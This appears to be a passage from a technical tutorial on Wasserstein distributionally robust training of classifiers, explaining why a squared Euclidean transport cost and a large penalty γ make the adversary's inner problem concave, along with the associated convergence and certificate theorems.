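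With a finite κ, the modeller must decide how far a feature vector would have to move to be as surprising as a wrong label, and both kinds of change draw on the same budget. At ρ = 0.05 and κ = 1, the adversary can leave the features unchanged and flip 5 per cent of the labels, which may be far more label noise than the data contain. A finite κ also increases the computation for a neural network, because the adversary must search for the best features under every possible label. With ten classes of digits, each training example needs ten runs of gradient ascent instead of one.

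## Why the squared Euclidean cost was chosen

With label changes forbidden, the adversary's designer must still choose c_x, the cost of moving features. Sinha and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance, mostly because it makes computation easier. Squared distance curves upwards by the same amount in every direction, so subtracting a large enough multiple of it from a smooth loss leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

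### Cancelling the loss's curvature

Fix a model and a data point (x₀, y₀), and write ℓ(x) for the loss at features x with the label held at y₀. The adversary maximises

ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖².

Suppose the gradient of ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L, the curvature bound. Along any straight line, the second derivative of ℓ is then at most L, and that of ‖x − x₀‖² is exactly 2. The inner objective ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² therefore has a second derivative of at most L − 2γ, which is negative if γ > L/2. The objective is then strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and it has exactly one maximum.

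Sinha and colleagues give the condition as γ ≥ L (strictly, strong concavity needs γ > L), because they allow any 1-strongly convex cost. Such a cost lies above each of its tangent planes by at least ½‖h‖² at a displacement h from the point of contact. The squared distance lies above its tangent planes by exactly ‖h‖², which makes it 2-strongly convex, so a γ half as large is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the threshold at L/2. Some papers use half the squared distance as the cost, which makes the threshold L again.

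We can check the constant on quadratic losses. In linear regression, the squared error has second derivative 2‖θ‖² along θ, so L/2 = ‖θ‖², which matches the threshold we found earlier by completing the square. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) uses the squared length of a data point's projection onto a subspace as the loss. Here L = 2, so L/2 = 1, and the surrogate is finite only for γ > 1, where it equals γ/(γ − 1) times the original loss.

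For other losses, L/2 can be higher than necessary, because the penalty only has to cancel upward curvature, while L also bounds downward curvature. For example, a loss that curves downwards everywhere needs no penalty.

A loss with corners has no finite L. For example, a network can build ℓ(x) = |x| from two ReLU units. With the starting point x₀ = 0, the penalized loss is |x| − γx², which has two maxima, at ±1/(2γ), and a local minimum between them for every γ > 0. At γ = 1,000, the maxima are 0.0005 from the starting point. Increasing γ brings them closer together but never merges them. This is one reason Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the corner of a ReLU with an exponential curve.

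### How far each example moves

At the adversary's best point x*, the gradient of ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² is zero. Hence ∇ℓ(x*) = 2γ(x* − x₀), or

x* − x₀ = ∇ℓ(x*)/(2γ).

The example moves to x* in the direction in which the loss rises fastest at x*, by a distance proportional to the slope there. The equation holds at any γ, provided x* is not at a limit such as a pixel's maximum brightness. It also holds at every lower local maximum and every local minimum, so when γ is below the threshold, a point that satisfies the equation may not be the best one.

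When γ is large, x* is close to x₀ and the gradient at the start will do. The move is then roughly ∇ℓ(x₀)/(2γ). It raises the loss by about ‖∇ℓ(x₀)‖²/(2γ) and costs half of that, so

φ_γ ≈ ℓ(x₀) + ‖∇ℓ(x₀)‖²/(4γ).

When γ is large, robust training is therefore close to ordinary training with an added penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the features. A better approximation to the adversary's displacement of x₀ is (2γI − H)⁻¹∇ℓ(x₀), where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at x₀. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) identify this as a regularised Newton step. For linear regression the approximation is exact, and it gives the distance |r|‖θ‖/(γ − ‖θ‖²) found earlier.

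The transport cost of moving an example is ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖²/(4γ²), so an example with twice the slope at its destination uses four times as much of the budget. In logistic regression with a single feature, a coefficient of 1 and γ = 0.5 (well above the threshold of 0.125), an example classified correctly with a margin of 3 moves 0.05, one on the boundary moves 0.66, and one misclassified with a margin of −3 moves 0.98. In a data set of only these three, the misclassified example accounts for 69 per cent of the transport cost and the correctly classified one for 0.2 per cent.

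Using the budget on an example that is already misclassified causes no new mistakes. Under the 0–1 loss of the earlier four-point example, the adversary would use none of its budget this way. Neural networks, however, train on smooth losses, which keep rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

The same rule divides the cost of a move among the features. If the loss has slopes of 3 and 1 along two features, the adversary moves three times as far along the first as along the second, and the first accounts for 90 per cent of the cost. The adversary still moves along the flatter feature because the first steps there add almost nothing to the cost, which rises at a rate of 2γs per unit of length at a distance s from the start.

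When the loss is linear in the features, every example has the same gradient, so the adversary moves them all the same distance in the same direction. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) proves that such a uniform shift is a worst case for any power p ≥ 1 of Euclidean distance. At p = 1 it is one of many worst cases, because moving only half the examples, but twice as far, has the same transport cost and raises the average loss by the same amount.

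### The loss cos(x) above and below the threshold

A loss of cos(x) on a single feature shows what happens above and below the threshold L/2. Its second derivative is never above 1, so L = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The training example starts at x = π, where the loss is at its minimum of −1.

One can picture the surrogate by lowering an upward parabola, v + γ(x − π)², onto the graph of the loss until the two touch. The height v of the vertex is then φ_γ, and the points of contact are the adversary's best destinations. The parabola narrows as γ increases. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues identify the surrogate as the negative of the Moreau envelope of −ℓ. Taking a Moreau envelope is a standard way to smooth a function in convex analysis.

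At γ = 0.6, the parabola is narrow enough to reach the bottom of the trough. The starting point is the only maximum, and φ = −1. At γ = 0.1, the parabola is too wide to fit and rests on the slopes at either side. The stationary points satisfy sin u = 0.2u, where u = x − π, so they are u = 0 and u ≈ ±2.6. The two outer points are the maxima. The loss there is 0.85 and the cost of moving there is 0.67, so φ is about 0.18.

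Gradient ascent from x = π never finds either maximum. The loss and the penalty are both flat at the bottom of the trough, so the gradient is exactly zero and the algorithm never moves. It returns −1 instead of 0.18, even though the starting point is now a local minimum.

Moving the example slightly to one side fixes this, but slowly. If the example starts 0.01 from π, fifteen steps of size 0.5 move it only 1.36 of the 2.6 it has to travel. Its loss minus the penalty is then −0.39, still far below 0.18.

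Just below the threshold, missing the maxima causes only a small error. At γ = 0.45, the maxima lie 0.79 from the start and φ is about −0.985, so an algorithm that stays at the start is off by only 0.015. At γ = 0.1, its error is 1.18.

Keeping γ above the threshold L/2 weakens the adversary. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, no example moves further than G/(2γ), which is then less than G/L. In the cosine example, this limits every move to less than 1, and the adversary doesn't move a point at x = π at all. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' main complaint about the concave regime is that a penalty high enough for concavity keeps the perturbed points close to the data, and the robust risk falls back towards the ordinary one.

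### Other ways to price a move

The table compares five costs on a linear loss with slopes of 3 and 1 at γ = 5. The Bregman divergence in the fourth row uses the function 4x₁² + x₂², and the cost in the last row allows Euclidean moves of up to 0.3.

| Cost of moving features | Upward curvature of the cost | Best move | Does a high enough γ make the inner problem concave for every smooth loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
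| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 in every direction | (0.3, 0.1) | Yes |
| Unsquared Euclidean distance | None along the line from the start | None | No |
| Squared ∞-norm | None in some directions | (0.4, 0.4) | No |
| Bregman divergence | 8 and 2 along the two features | (0.075, 0.1) | Yes, if its generating function is strongly convex |
| Zero up to 0.3, infinite beyond | None inside the ball | (0.28, 0.09) | No |

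#### The unsquared distance

The unsquared distance grows at a constant rate along a straight line from the starting point. As in logistic regression, the adversary gains nothing by moving if γ is at least G, the steepest slope of the loss. If γ is lower, the adversary may gain by moving, but the cost has no curvature along that line and so cannot remove extra peaks in the adversary's objective there.

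In the cosine example with γ = 0.6, the start is now a local maximum with value −1, because the V-shaped penalty pulls back from both sides. Gradient ascent would miss the two better maxima, which are 2.5 away and have value −0.7, even after a small nudge. The adversary's best move is also discontinuous in γ. It stays at the start when γ is above about 0.725 and jumps 2.33 away when γ is just below that.

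Linear costs pose a further difficulty when the loss is unbounded. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats them separately, in an appendix, because a loss with linear growth grows at the same order as the cost. In the table's example, the adversary does not move at γ = 5, but its gain is unbounded for any γ below √10 ≈ 3.16.

#### Other powers of the distance

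The second derivative of s^p is p(p − 1)s^(p−2). For p above 2, it is zero at the starting point. With a cost of (x − π)⁴ in the cosine example, the starting point therefore remains a local minimum for every γ. For p between 1 and 2, the curvature is large near the starting point and shrinks toward zero with distance. On features with a fixed range, such as pixel values, it stays above some positive level, so a high enough γ still works. On unbounded features, only p = 2 keeps the curvature above a positive level everywhere.

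#### The squared ∞-norm

The ∞-norm of a displacement is its largest coordinate change, and it suits an attacker who may alter every pixel slightly. Once one pixel has changed by 0.1, the adversary can change every other pixel by up to 0.1 without increasing the cost. Because the cost is flat in those directions, it cannot cancel any upward curvature of the loss there. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their computational guarantee fails for this cost.

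Ordinary gradient ascent also performs poorly with the squared supremum-norm cost. At each step, the penalty pulls back only the coordinates currently tied for the largest change, often just one, while the loss pushes all of them outwards. Sinha and colleagues therefore propose a proximal heuristic that alternates between taking a gradient step on the loss alone and cutting every coordinate change larger than a cap β back to β. They choose β so that the total amount cut equals 2γβ times the step size.

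For example, suppose the gradient step leaves changes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and 2γ times the step size is 1. A cap of 0.233 removes 0.167 from the first change and 0.067 from the second, for a total equal to the cap, leaving changes of 0.233, 0.233 and 0.1. Finding the cap only requires sorting the coordinates. The second step is exact, but the whole procedure is a heuristic because the inner problem may have several peaks.

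The paper's introduction describes squared p-norms with p ≥ 1 as the typical costs, but the concavity argument doesn't hold for all of them. The squared 1-norm, which is the square of the summed absolute changes, also has flat directions, because shifting part of a change from one pixel to another can leave the sum the same. For p > 2, the squared p-norm has no curvature in a second coordinate when only the first has changed. The argument covers 1 < p ≤ 2, and the Euclidean case, p = 2, is the simplest.

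#### Bregman divergences

Sinha and colleagues also mention Bregman divergences, though they did not test any. Given a differentiable convex function h, the Bregman divergence from x₀ to x is

h(x) − h(x₀) − ∇h(x₀)·(x − x₀),

the height of h at x above the plane that touches it at x₀. With h(x) = ‖x‖² this is the squared Euclidean distance. As a function of x, the divergence has the same curvature as h, whatever the starting point. If h is m-strongly convex, the inner problem is strongly concave for γ > L/m.

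A weighted sum of squares can penalize changes to some features more than others, which is useful when one feature is an age in years and another is an income in euros. The weight then appears in the denominator of the move formula, so a weight of 4 reduces the first feature's move in the table from 0.3 to 0.075.

More unusual choices of h make the cost depend on where a feature starts. With h equal to the sum of x log x over the pixels, brightening a pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 has a cost of 0.039, while brightening it from 0.8 to 0.9 has a cost of 0.006. This might suit images in which the same change is more noticeable in dark areas. But brightening a pixel that starts at exactly 0 has infinite cost, so the adversary can never do it, and most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black.

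#### Zero or infinity

The pointwise adversary's cost is 0 up to distance ε and ∞ beyond it. Multiplying this cost by γ leaves it unchanged, so raising γ cannot weaken the adversary or simplify its problem. Within the ε-ball, the adversary must still maximize the original loss, with all its local maxima.

Kim and Kwon (September 2026) found that this cost also causes statistical problems. They wanted central limit theorems, which describe how the robust risk computed from n random examples varies around its average. They call the cost "too singular" for this, partly because the lowest achievable error rate jumps in their three-class example.

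The classifiers also fail to converge in that example. When the third class lies exactly 1 from the origin, the robust classifier must give each class a probability of one third at the origin. When the third class is any further away, it can't reach the origin, and the classifier must give it a probability of zero there. As the extra distance shrinks, the third class's probability at the origin stays at zero, then jumps to one third when the extra distance reaches zero.

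Kim and Kwon therefore replace the cost with smoother ones, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. As p grows, this cost tends to 0 inside the ball and to infinity outside it, so the pointwise adversary is the limiting case. With p = 2 and Euclidean distance, the cost is the squared Euclidean cost with γ = 1/ε². For these smoother costs, they prove that √n times the deviation of the robust risk from its mean approaches a normal distribution if the dual problem has a unique solution. They also prove that as the data approach a limiting distribution, some subsequence of the robust classifiers and worst attacks converges to an optimal pair for that limit.

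These theorems apply to an idealised learner that can use any classifier and whose loss is the probability placed on wrong classes, not to a neural network trained by gradient descent. The counterexample rules out a general theorem for the pointwise cost, but it depends on three point masses at exactly the critical distance, and such jumps may be rare in real data. Any p > 1 satisfies Kim and Kwon's conditions, so their results support smooth costs in general, and the case for p = 2 in particular still rests on curvature.

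### The authors' own reason for Euclidean attacks

Sinha and colleagues justify the Euclidean norm in their experimental section by the kind of attack it represents. Earlier work had mostly considered ∞-norm attacks, which allow imperceptible changes to every feature at once. Sinha and colleagues argue that in most scenarios it is reasonable to defend against weaker adversaries who change influential features more.

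The Euclidean adversary does behave this way, as the move formula shows. It is also weaker than an adversary with the same numerical limit on each pixel. On a 784-pixel image, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can cover a Euclidean distance of 2.8, which is 28 times as far as an attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.1 can go.

But Sinha and colleagues offer no evidence that real attackers concentrate on influential features. The argument would also support the squared 1-norm, under which the adversary in the table would change only the steeper feature. Unlike the squared 1-norm, the squared Euclidean distance makes the inner problem tractable.

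### Pixel distance and visible change

A cost on features should be low for changes that preserve an example's meaning and high for changes that alter it. For images, Euclidean distance between pixels often does the reverse. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which can produce a large distance even though people hardly notice it. Removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while producing only a small distance. Euclidean distance treats all pixels alike, wherever they are in the image.

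Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between 0 and 1, for a squared distance of 40. The distance is 6.3, about two thirds of the average Euclidean length of an image in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which Sinha and colleagues tested their method. If whitening ten pixels is enough to close the gaps in a 3 and turn it into an 8, the squared distance is only 10, so the adversary's cost is four times as high for the harmless shift.

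Before Wasserstein training reached neural networks, researchers on adversarial examples knew that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges this and uses three distances: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel. It uses these three because most existing work had used one of them.

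In a behavioural study, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*) found that no pixel p-norm from p = 0 to p = ∞ fitted human perception. This counts against the ∞-norm as much as the Euclidean norm, so it is not a reason to return to the usual attacks. Sinha and colleagues remark that ∞-norm attacks with a large budget can make an image unrecognisable.

How much this matters depends on the budget. If every allowed change is too small to see, a crude distance can still define a useful set of attacks, though it leaves out large but harmless changes such as shifts. With a larger budget, the adversary can change the input's meaning, and the fixed label may then be wrong.

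#### Distance in a learned feature space

Volpi and colleagues, who include two of the three authors of the 2017 paper, replied by moving the cost from pixels to a network's internal features. Let g(x) be the output of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes its class scores. Their cost is

½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² + ∞·1{y ≠ y′}.

The goal was to train models that would work in unseen settings, such as a new city or different weather for a self-driving car. This required an adversary that could make large changes to pixels without changing the content, for example by adding colour to a greyscale image. The choice of cost relied on earlier findings that distances between learned features typically match differences in meaning.

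Part of the curvature argument survives. As a function of g(x), the usual classification loss is smooth, with a curvature bound that depends only on the final layer's weights. An adversary who could choose any feature vector would face a strongly concave problem at a high enough price. At a high price, such an adversary adds roughly

‖θ_y − Σ p_j θ_j‖²/(2γ)

to the loss, where θ_j is the final layer's weight vector for class j, p_j is the predicted probability of that class, and y is the true class. (Volpi and colleagues print the coefficient as 1/γ, but their halved cost gives 1/(2γ).) Unlike an ordinary norm penalty, this term does not pull the weights towards zero. It pulls the average weight vector towards that of the correct class, and it vanishes when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1.

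But the adversary has to choose pixels, and g is a neural network. As a function of x, the distance ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖² can have flat stretches and several valleys, so a high γ no longer guarantees that the inner problem has a single peak. Volpi and colleagues say that the inner problem is easy when the cost is strongly convex in x, and that this is provably so for any linear network. But if a linear network has fewer features than pixels, some changes to the image leave the features unchanged, so the cost is flat in those directions and not strongly convex. The loss is flat there too, so the inner problem is still concave, but it has many equally good maxima. For real networks, Volpi and colleagues use gradient ascent without a guarantee.

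The cost also depends on the model being tested. If a network doubles all its features and halves its final weights, its predictions do not change, but every transport cost becomes four times as large. The network then looks more robust at the same γ, although it is no better. The training gradient of Volpi and colleagues leaves out the effect of the weights on the cost, so it does not directly encourage this rescaling. Even so, the same γ may not be comparable between two networks, or between early and late training of one network.

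Learned distances also have errors. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits a pointwise adversary with a learned distance called LPIPS, which compares normalised activations from several layers of a network. Such comparisons correlate well with human judgements of similarity on ordinary images, but an adversary searches for the images on which the distance is wrong. *E-LPIPS* (2019) tested attacks that kept each image within a small Euclidean distance of the original, and the altered images still looked very much like the originals. The attacks nevertheless raised the LPIPS distance between the two to 1.74 times the average LPIPS distance between different images in the data set with one network, and to 3.12 times with another. Sen and colleagues found that neither deep-network features nor two hand-designed alternatives fit human perception in their study.

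A fixed linear representation avoids some of these problems. If the designer chooses a matrix A before training and uses the cost ‖A(x − x₀)‖², the cost is still quadratic and does not change with the model. When A is invertible, the inner problem is strongly concave for γ above L/(2a²), where a is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies related squared costs that keep labels fixed and assign infinite cost to movement in some directions. The resulting penalty excludes any part of the coefficients that only forbidden moves could exploit. Such a cost can encode what the designer knows about which linear changes are harmless. However, a one-pixel shift changes different pixels in every image, so a matrix that gives it a low cost for all images must also give a low cost to many other changes.

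## What a large γ guarantees

When the cost is the squared distance between raw features and γ is above L/2, every inner problem has a single peak. Sinha and colleagues use this to prove that training converges at the usual rate, that a number computed from the training data bounds the worst average loss in the population, and that the achieved radius measured on the training data is close to its population value. The bound holds for every γ, but computing it reliably requires a large γ.

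### The WRM algorithm

WRM is the label Sinha and colleagues give their training procedure. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw an example (x₀, y₀) at random from the training data.
2. Starting from x₀, run gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − γ‖x − x₀‖², and stop at a point x̂ whose value is within δ of the maximum.
3. Replace θ by θ − α∇_θ ℓ(θ; (x̂, y₀)), where α is the step size.

Their experiments used 15 ascent steps per example. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

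Above the threshold, a few ascent steps are enough. With an ascent step size of 1/(2γ), a step from x_k lands at x₀ + ∇ℓ(x_k)/(2γ). The best point x* satisfies x* = x₀ + ∇ℓ(x*)/(2γ), so subtracting the two gives

‖x_{k+1} − x*‖ = ‖∇ℓ(x_k) − ∇ℓ(x*)‖/(2γ) ≤ (L/2γ)‖x_k − x*‖.

Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance by at most L/(2γ), which is below 1 exactly when γ is above the threshold. At γ = L, 15 steps cut the distance by a factor of at least 32,768.

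### Danskin's theorem

A change in θ affects φ_γ in two ways, because it changes the loss at x* and also shifts x* itself. The third step of the algorithm ignores the shift. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, justifies this. The inner objective is flat in x at its maximum, so a small shift of x* by h changes the value only by something of order ‖h‖². If x* is unique and moves smoothly with θ, the shift has no first-order effect, and

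∇_θ φ_γ(θ; (x₀, y₀)) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; (x*, y₀)).

We can check this in linear regression with one feature, x₀ = 1, y₀ = 1, θ = 0.5 and γ = 1. The formula φ_γ = γr²/(γ − θ²) has slope −0.889 in θ. The adversary moves x₀ to 0.667, where the residual is also 0.667. The slope of the ordinary squared error at that point is −2·0.667·0.667 = −0.889, whereas at the original point it is −1.

With several maximisers, φ_γ has a kink, and a descent step that uses the gradient at only one of them can increase φ_γ. Suppose the loss gradients with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) at one maximiser and (1, −2) at another. A small step of −η(1, 2) lowers the loss at the first by 5η but raises it at the second by 3η, so φ_γ rises by 3η. A small step along (−1, 0) would lower the loss at both maximisers.

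*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential paper on pointwise adversarial training, has an error in its argument for a corollary. It shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient at any maximiser and concludes that the loss falls in the opposite direction, which does not follow at a kink. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a correction by Latorre and colleagues (2023), who use several adversarial examples to approximate the direction of steepest descent. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) correctly states that a unique maximiser makes the robust loss differentiable, and that otherwise the gradient at a maximiser is only a subgradient.

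The theorem also assumes an exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to approximate maximisers, though training with them seems to work in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), practitioners usually stop the ascent early, and a substantially suboptimal point can send the update in the wrong direction.

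Above the threshold, neither problem is serious. The inner objective is (2γ − L)-strongly concave, so it has exactly one maximiser. Any point whose value is within δ of the maximum lies within √(2δ/(2γ − L)) of that maximiser. Sinha and colleagues use a more general cost and write γ − L where the formulas below have 2γ − L.

### Convergence of training (Theorem 2)

The convergence theorem needs three more constants. L_θθ limits how fast the parameter gradient ∇_θ ℓ changes with θ, L_θx limits how fast it changes with x, and L_xθ limits how fast the feature gradient ∇_x ℓ changes with θ. The best destination x* then moves by at most L_xθ/(2γ − L) per unit of change in θ, and the gradient of φ_γ has Lipschitz constant

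L_φ = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/(2γ − L).

Let F(θ) be the average of φ_γ, let Δ be the amount by which F at the start exceeds its lowest value, and let σ² bound the variance of the gradient from a single example. Theorem 2 says that after T updates with a suitable constant step size,

average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² over the updates ≤ σ√(8L_φΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/(2γ − L).

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex objective, so four times as many updates halve it. The second term comes from stopping the ascent early and does not shrink with T. To reduce it, the learner must solve the inner problem more accurately.

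The table shows both effects for a loss where L and the three other constants equal 1, so the threshold is γ = 0.5.

| γ | Distance to x* that 15 ascent steps may leave | L_φ | Fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than a billionth | 1.3 | 0.67δ |
| 1 | 0.003 per cent | 2 | 2δ |
| 0.6 | 6 per cent | 6 | 10δ |
| 0.51 | 74 per cent | 51 | 100δ |

The number of updates needed to bring the first term to a given value is proportional to L_φ, so γ = 0.51 requires about 25 times as many updates as γ = 1. The smaller γ also requires a much more accurate inner solution, even though ascent is slowest at that value.

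A small gradient means only that θ is close to a stationary point of F, which could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, as in ordinary neural-network training. If the loss is convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues say that efficient methods solve the problem itself at the 1/√T rate.

### The certificate (Theorem 3)

Let P₀ be the population from which the n training examples come, and suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Theorem 3 says that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

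max over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + (training average of φ_γ) + ε_n(t)

for all θ, ρ and γ at once. The learner cannot observe the left-hand side, which involves an unknown population and every distribution near it. The first two terms on the right are computable from the training data, and ε_n(t) allows for sampling error. Taking t = 3 gives 95 per cent confidence.

The proof applies the duality theorem to P₀ and then replaces the population average of φ_γ with the training average. This replacement introduces about as much error as it would for the ordinary loss. If the losses of two models never differ by more than a, their surrogates also differ by at most a, because the adversary's penalty is the same in both. The class of surrogates is therefore no richer than the class of losses.

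Neither step requires concavity, so 2γ − L does not appear. The paper's definition of ε_n(t) has an extra factor of γ, which is unnecessary here and which a corollary omits. The proof treats γ as fixed, but extending it to all γ at once adds only a term of order M/√n, because φ_γ never increases with γ.

#### Where the certificate is tight

In the linear regression example from the first section, with ‖θ‖ = 1, mean squared error 0.25 and sampling error ignored, the average surrogate at γ = 2 is 0.5, so the certificate is 0.5 + 2ρ. The exact worst risk is (0.5 + √ρ)². The two agree at ρ = 0.25, where both are 1. At ρ = 0.04 the certificate is 0.58 and the exact worst risk is 0.49, and at ρ = 1 they are 2.5 and 2.25.

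For the training distribution, the certificate equals the worst-case loss at the achieved radius ρ̂, which is the average transport cost of the adversary's moves at this γ. At ρ = ρ̂, the penalty that φ_γ subtracts cancels the term γρ̂, so the certificate equals the average loss on the moved examples. The adversary reaches that loss with a budget of exactly ρ̂, and by duality no adversary with the same budget can exceed it. For the population, the certificate can be loose by the sampling error.

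The theorem also applies to models trained in other ways. WRM minimises the average surrogate, so Sinha and colleagues expect its models to have the best certificates.

#### The achieved radius on new data (Theorem 4)

The achieved radius is itself an average over training examples, and θ was fitted to those examples. Theorem 4 shows that for large n it is close to the corresponding population average for every θ simultaneously. Suppose the features lie within distance B of the origin and the transport cost has slope at most L_c there. By the proof, the probability that the two averages differ by more than s for some θ is at most

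2N exp(−ns²/(32L_c²B²)),

where N is the number of balls of radius (2γ − L)s/(4L_cL_xθ) that it takes to cover the parameter set.

The covering argument works because similar models move an example to similar places. As γ falls towards the threshold, x* becomes more sensitive to θ, so the covering balls shrink. With d parameters, halving 2γ − L adds at most about 0.69d to log N, and the difference between the two averages still shrinks like √(d/n). At the threshold, the balls have radius zero, so the bound is void. Below it, a tiny change in θ can send an example to a different peak, with a very different transport cost.

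### An average, and what it leaves open

The certificate bounds the average loss, and this also bounds the error rate, because cross-entropy loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 on any misclassified example. If the certificate at radius ρ is 0.1, the model misclassifies at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14 per cent, of any distribution within that radius, though the adversary chooses which part.

A low average also does not protect any particular image. On a test set of 10,000 images, an adversary can move one image by 100√ρ if it leaves the others unchanged. With √ρ = 0.1, that is a distance of 10, more than the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image. The certificate also does not cover distributions outside the ball, including any with different label proportions.

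For attacks on a given test set, Sinha and colleagues use a version without the sampling term, their inequality (15):

test average of [max over ‖x − x₀‖² ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ; (x, y₀))] ≤ max over P with W_c(P, P_test) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + (test average of φ_γ).

P_test puts equal mass on each test example. The left-hand side is the average loss under a pointwise adversary with ε = √ρ. The first inequality holds because the Wasserstein adversary can do anything this adversary can, and the second follows from duality. The bound has no sampling error because it concerns only these test examples. It requires a label for each example, but Sinha and colleagues allow predicted labels. With predicted labels, it bounds how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the inputs.

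When the test set is a single example x₀, the same inequality bounds the loss by φ_γ + γρ for every x within √ρ of x₀. If this bound is below log 2, moving x₀ by at most √ρ cannot change the predicted class.

In logistic regression with one feature and a coefficient of 1, an example with a margin of 3 is at distance 3 from the boundary. At γ = 0.5, φ_γ is 0.050, and the inequality guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a distance of 1.13. At γ = 0.13, just above the threshold of 0.125, φ_γ is 0.054 and the guaranteed distance rises to 2.22. A lower γ therefore gives a better guarantee at large distances.

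### Computed certificates below the threshold

Theorem 3 remains true when γ is below the threshold. But φ_γ is a maximum, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower local maximum. The computed surrogate is then too small, and so is the computed certificate, which may fall below the loss it should bound.

In the earlier cosine example at γ = 0.1, ascent from π yields a surrogate of −1. At a radius of 6.74, the computed certificate is −1 + 0.67 = −0.33, but moving the point by 2.6 stays within that radius and gives a loss of 0.85.

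At the achieved radius, the computed certificate always equals the average loss on the moved examples. If the ascent found every maximum, this is the exact worst case. Otherwise, it is only the loss under one particular attack, which is a lower bound on the worst case. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the result whether the ascent found every maximum.

Incomplete ascent also understates φ_γ above the threshold, but there the error can be bounded. If g is the gradient of the inner objective at the stopping point, strong concavity implies that the maximum is at most ‖g‖²/(2(2γ − L)) higher. Adding this bound to each surrogate makes the certificate valid again. With ‖g‖ = 0.01 and 2γ − L = 0.02, the correction is 0.0025. The correction requires a reliable value of L. Below the threshold, a small gradient does not rule out a higher peak elsewhere.

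Training degrades more gently. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues study projected gradient descent on F with an adversary who may miss the best moves. If the loss is convex in θ and its parameter gradient never exceeds G_θ, then after H updates the averaged parameters satisfy

F(average θ) − lowest F ≤ G_θ‖θ_start − θ_best‖/√H + average adversarial error.

The adversarial error is the amount by which the adversary's moves fall short of the maximum. This result does not require concavity in x. It is consistent with the kink example, because a subgradient step on a convex function can raise the function and still bring θ closer to the best parameters. But the error is unknown below the threshold, and neural-network losses are not convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect a similar conclusion near local minima but do not prove it.

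### Hardness for ReLU networks

Running ascent for longer is not always enough to find better peaks. Sinha and colleagues consider a ReLU network where each coordinate of the input change has a lower and an upper limit. They adapt a proof by Katz and colleagues that encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical clauses, in the network's weights. An efficient method that always found the worst input change would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

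The problem in this lemma has no transport penalty. The result carries over to the inner problem on a bounded box when γ is low enough, because the penalty is then too small to affect whether the clauses have a solution. Like other NP-hardness results, it shows only that some weights make the problem hard, and trained networks could be easier.

According to Sinha and colleagues, smooth activations such as sigmoids or ELUs make distributionally robust optimisation tractable for deep learning. This is true only when γ is large enough. The function ELU(kx)/k is smooth for every k, but it approaches a ReLU as k grows, and its second derivative rises to k. A smooth network can therefore approximate a ReLU network as closely as we like, but a closer approximation means a larger L. Smoothness guarantees that a threshold for γ exists, but the threshold may be too high to be useful.

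### Bounding the curvature of a deep network

Proving that γ is high enough requires an upper bound on L. The obvious method is to multiply bounds for the individual layers. Suppose a network has ten layers, each of which stretches distances by at most 2 and has a derivative with Lipschitz constant 1. The whole network then stretches distances by at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each layer also adds to the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network's derivative. Its contribution is at most the square of the combined stretch of the layers before it, times the combined stretch of the layers after it. The ten contributions add up to about 524,000.

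Such a bound makes the certificate almost useless. With L = 524,000, γ must exceed 262,000, so keeping γρ below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square displacement √ρ below about 0.0006. The true L may be far lower, but it is hard to find.

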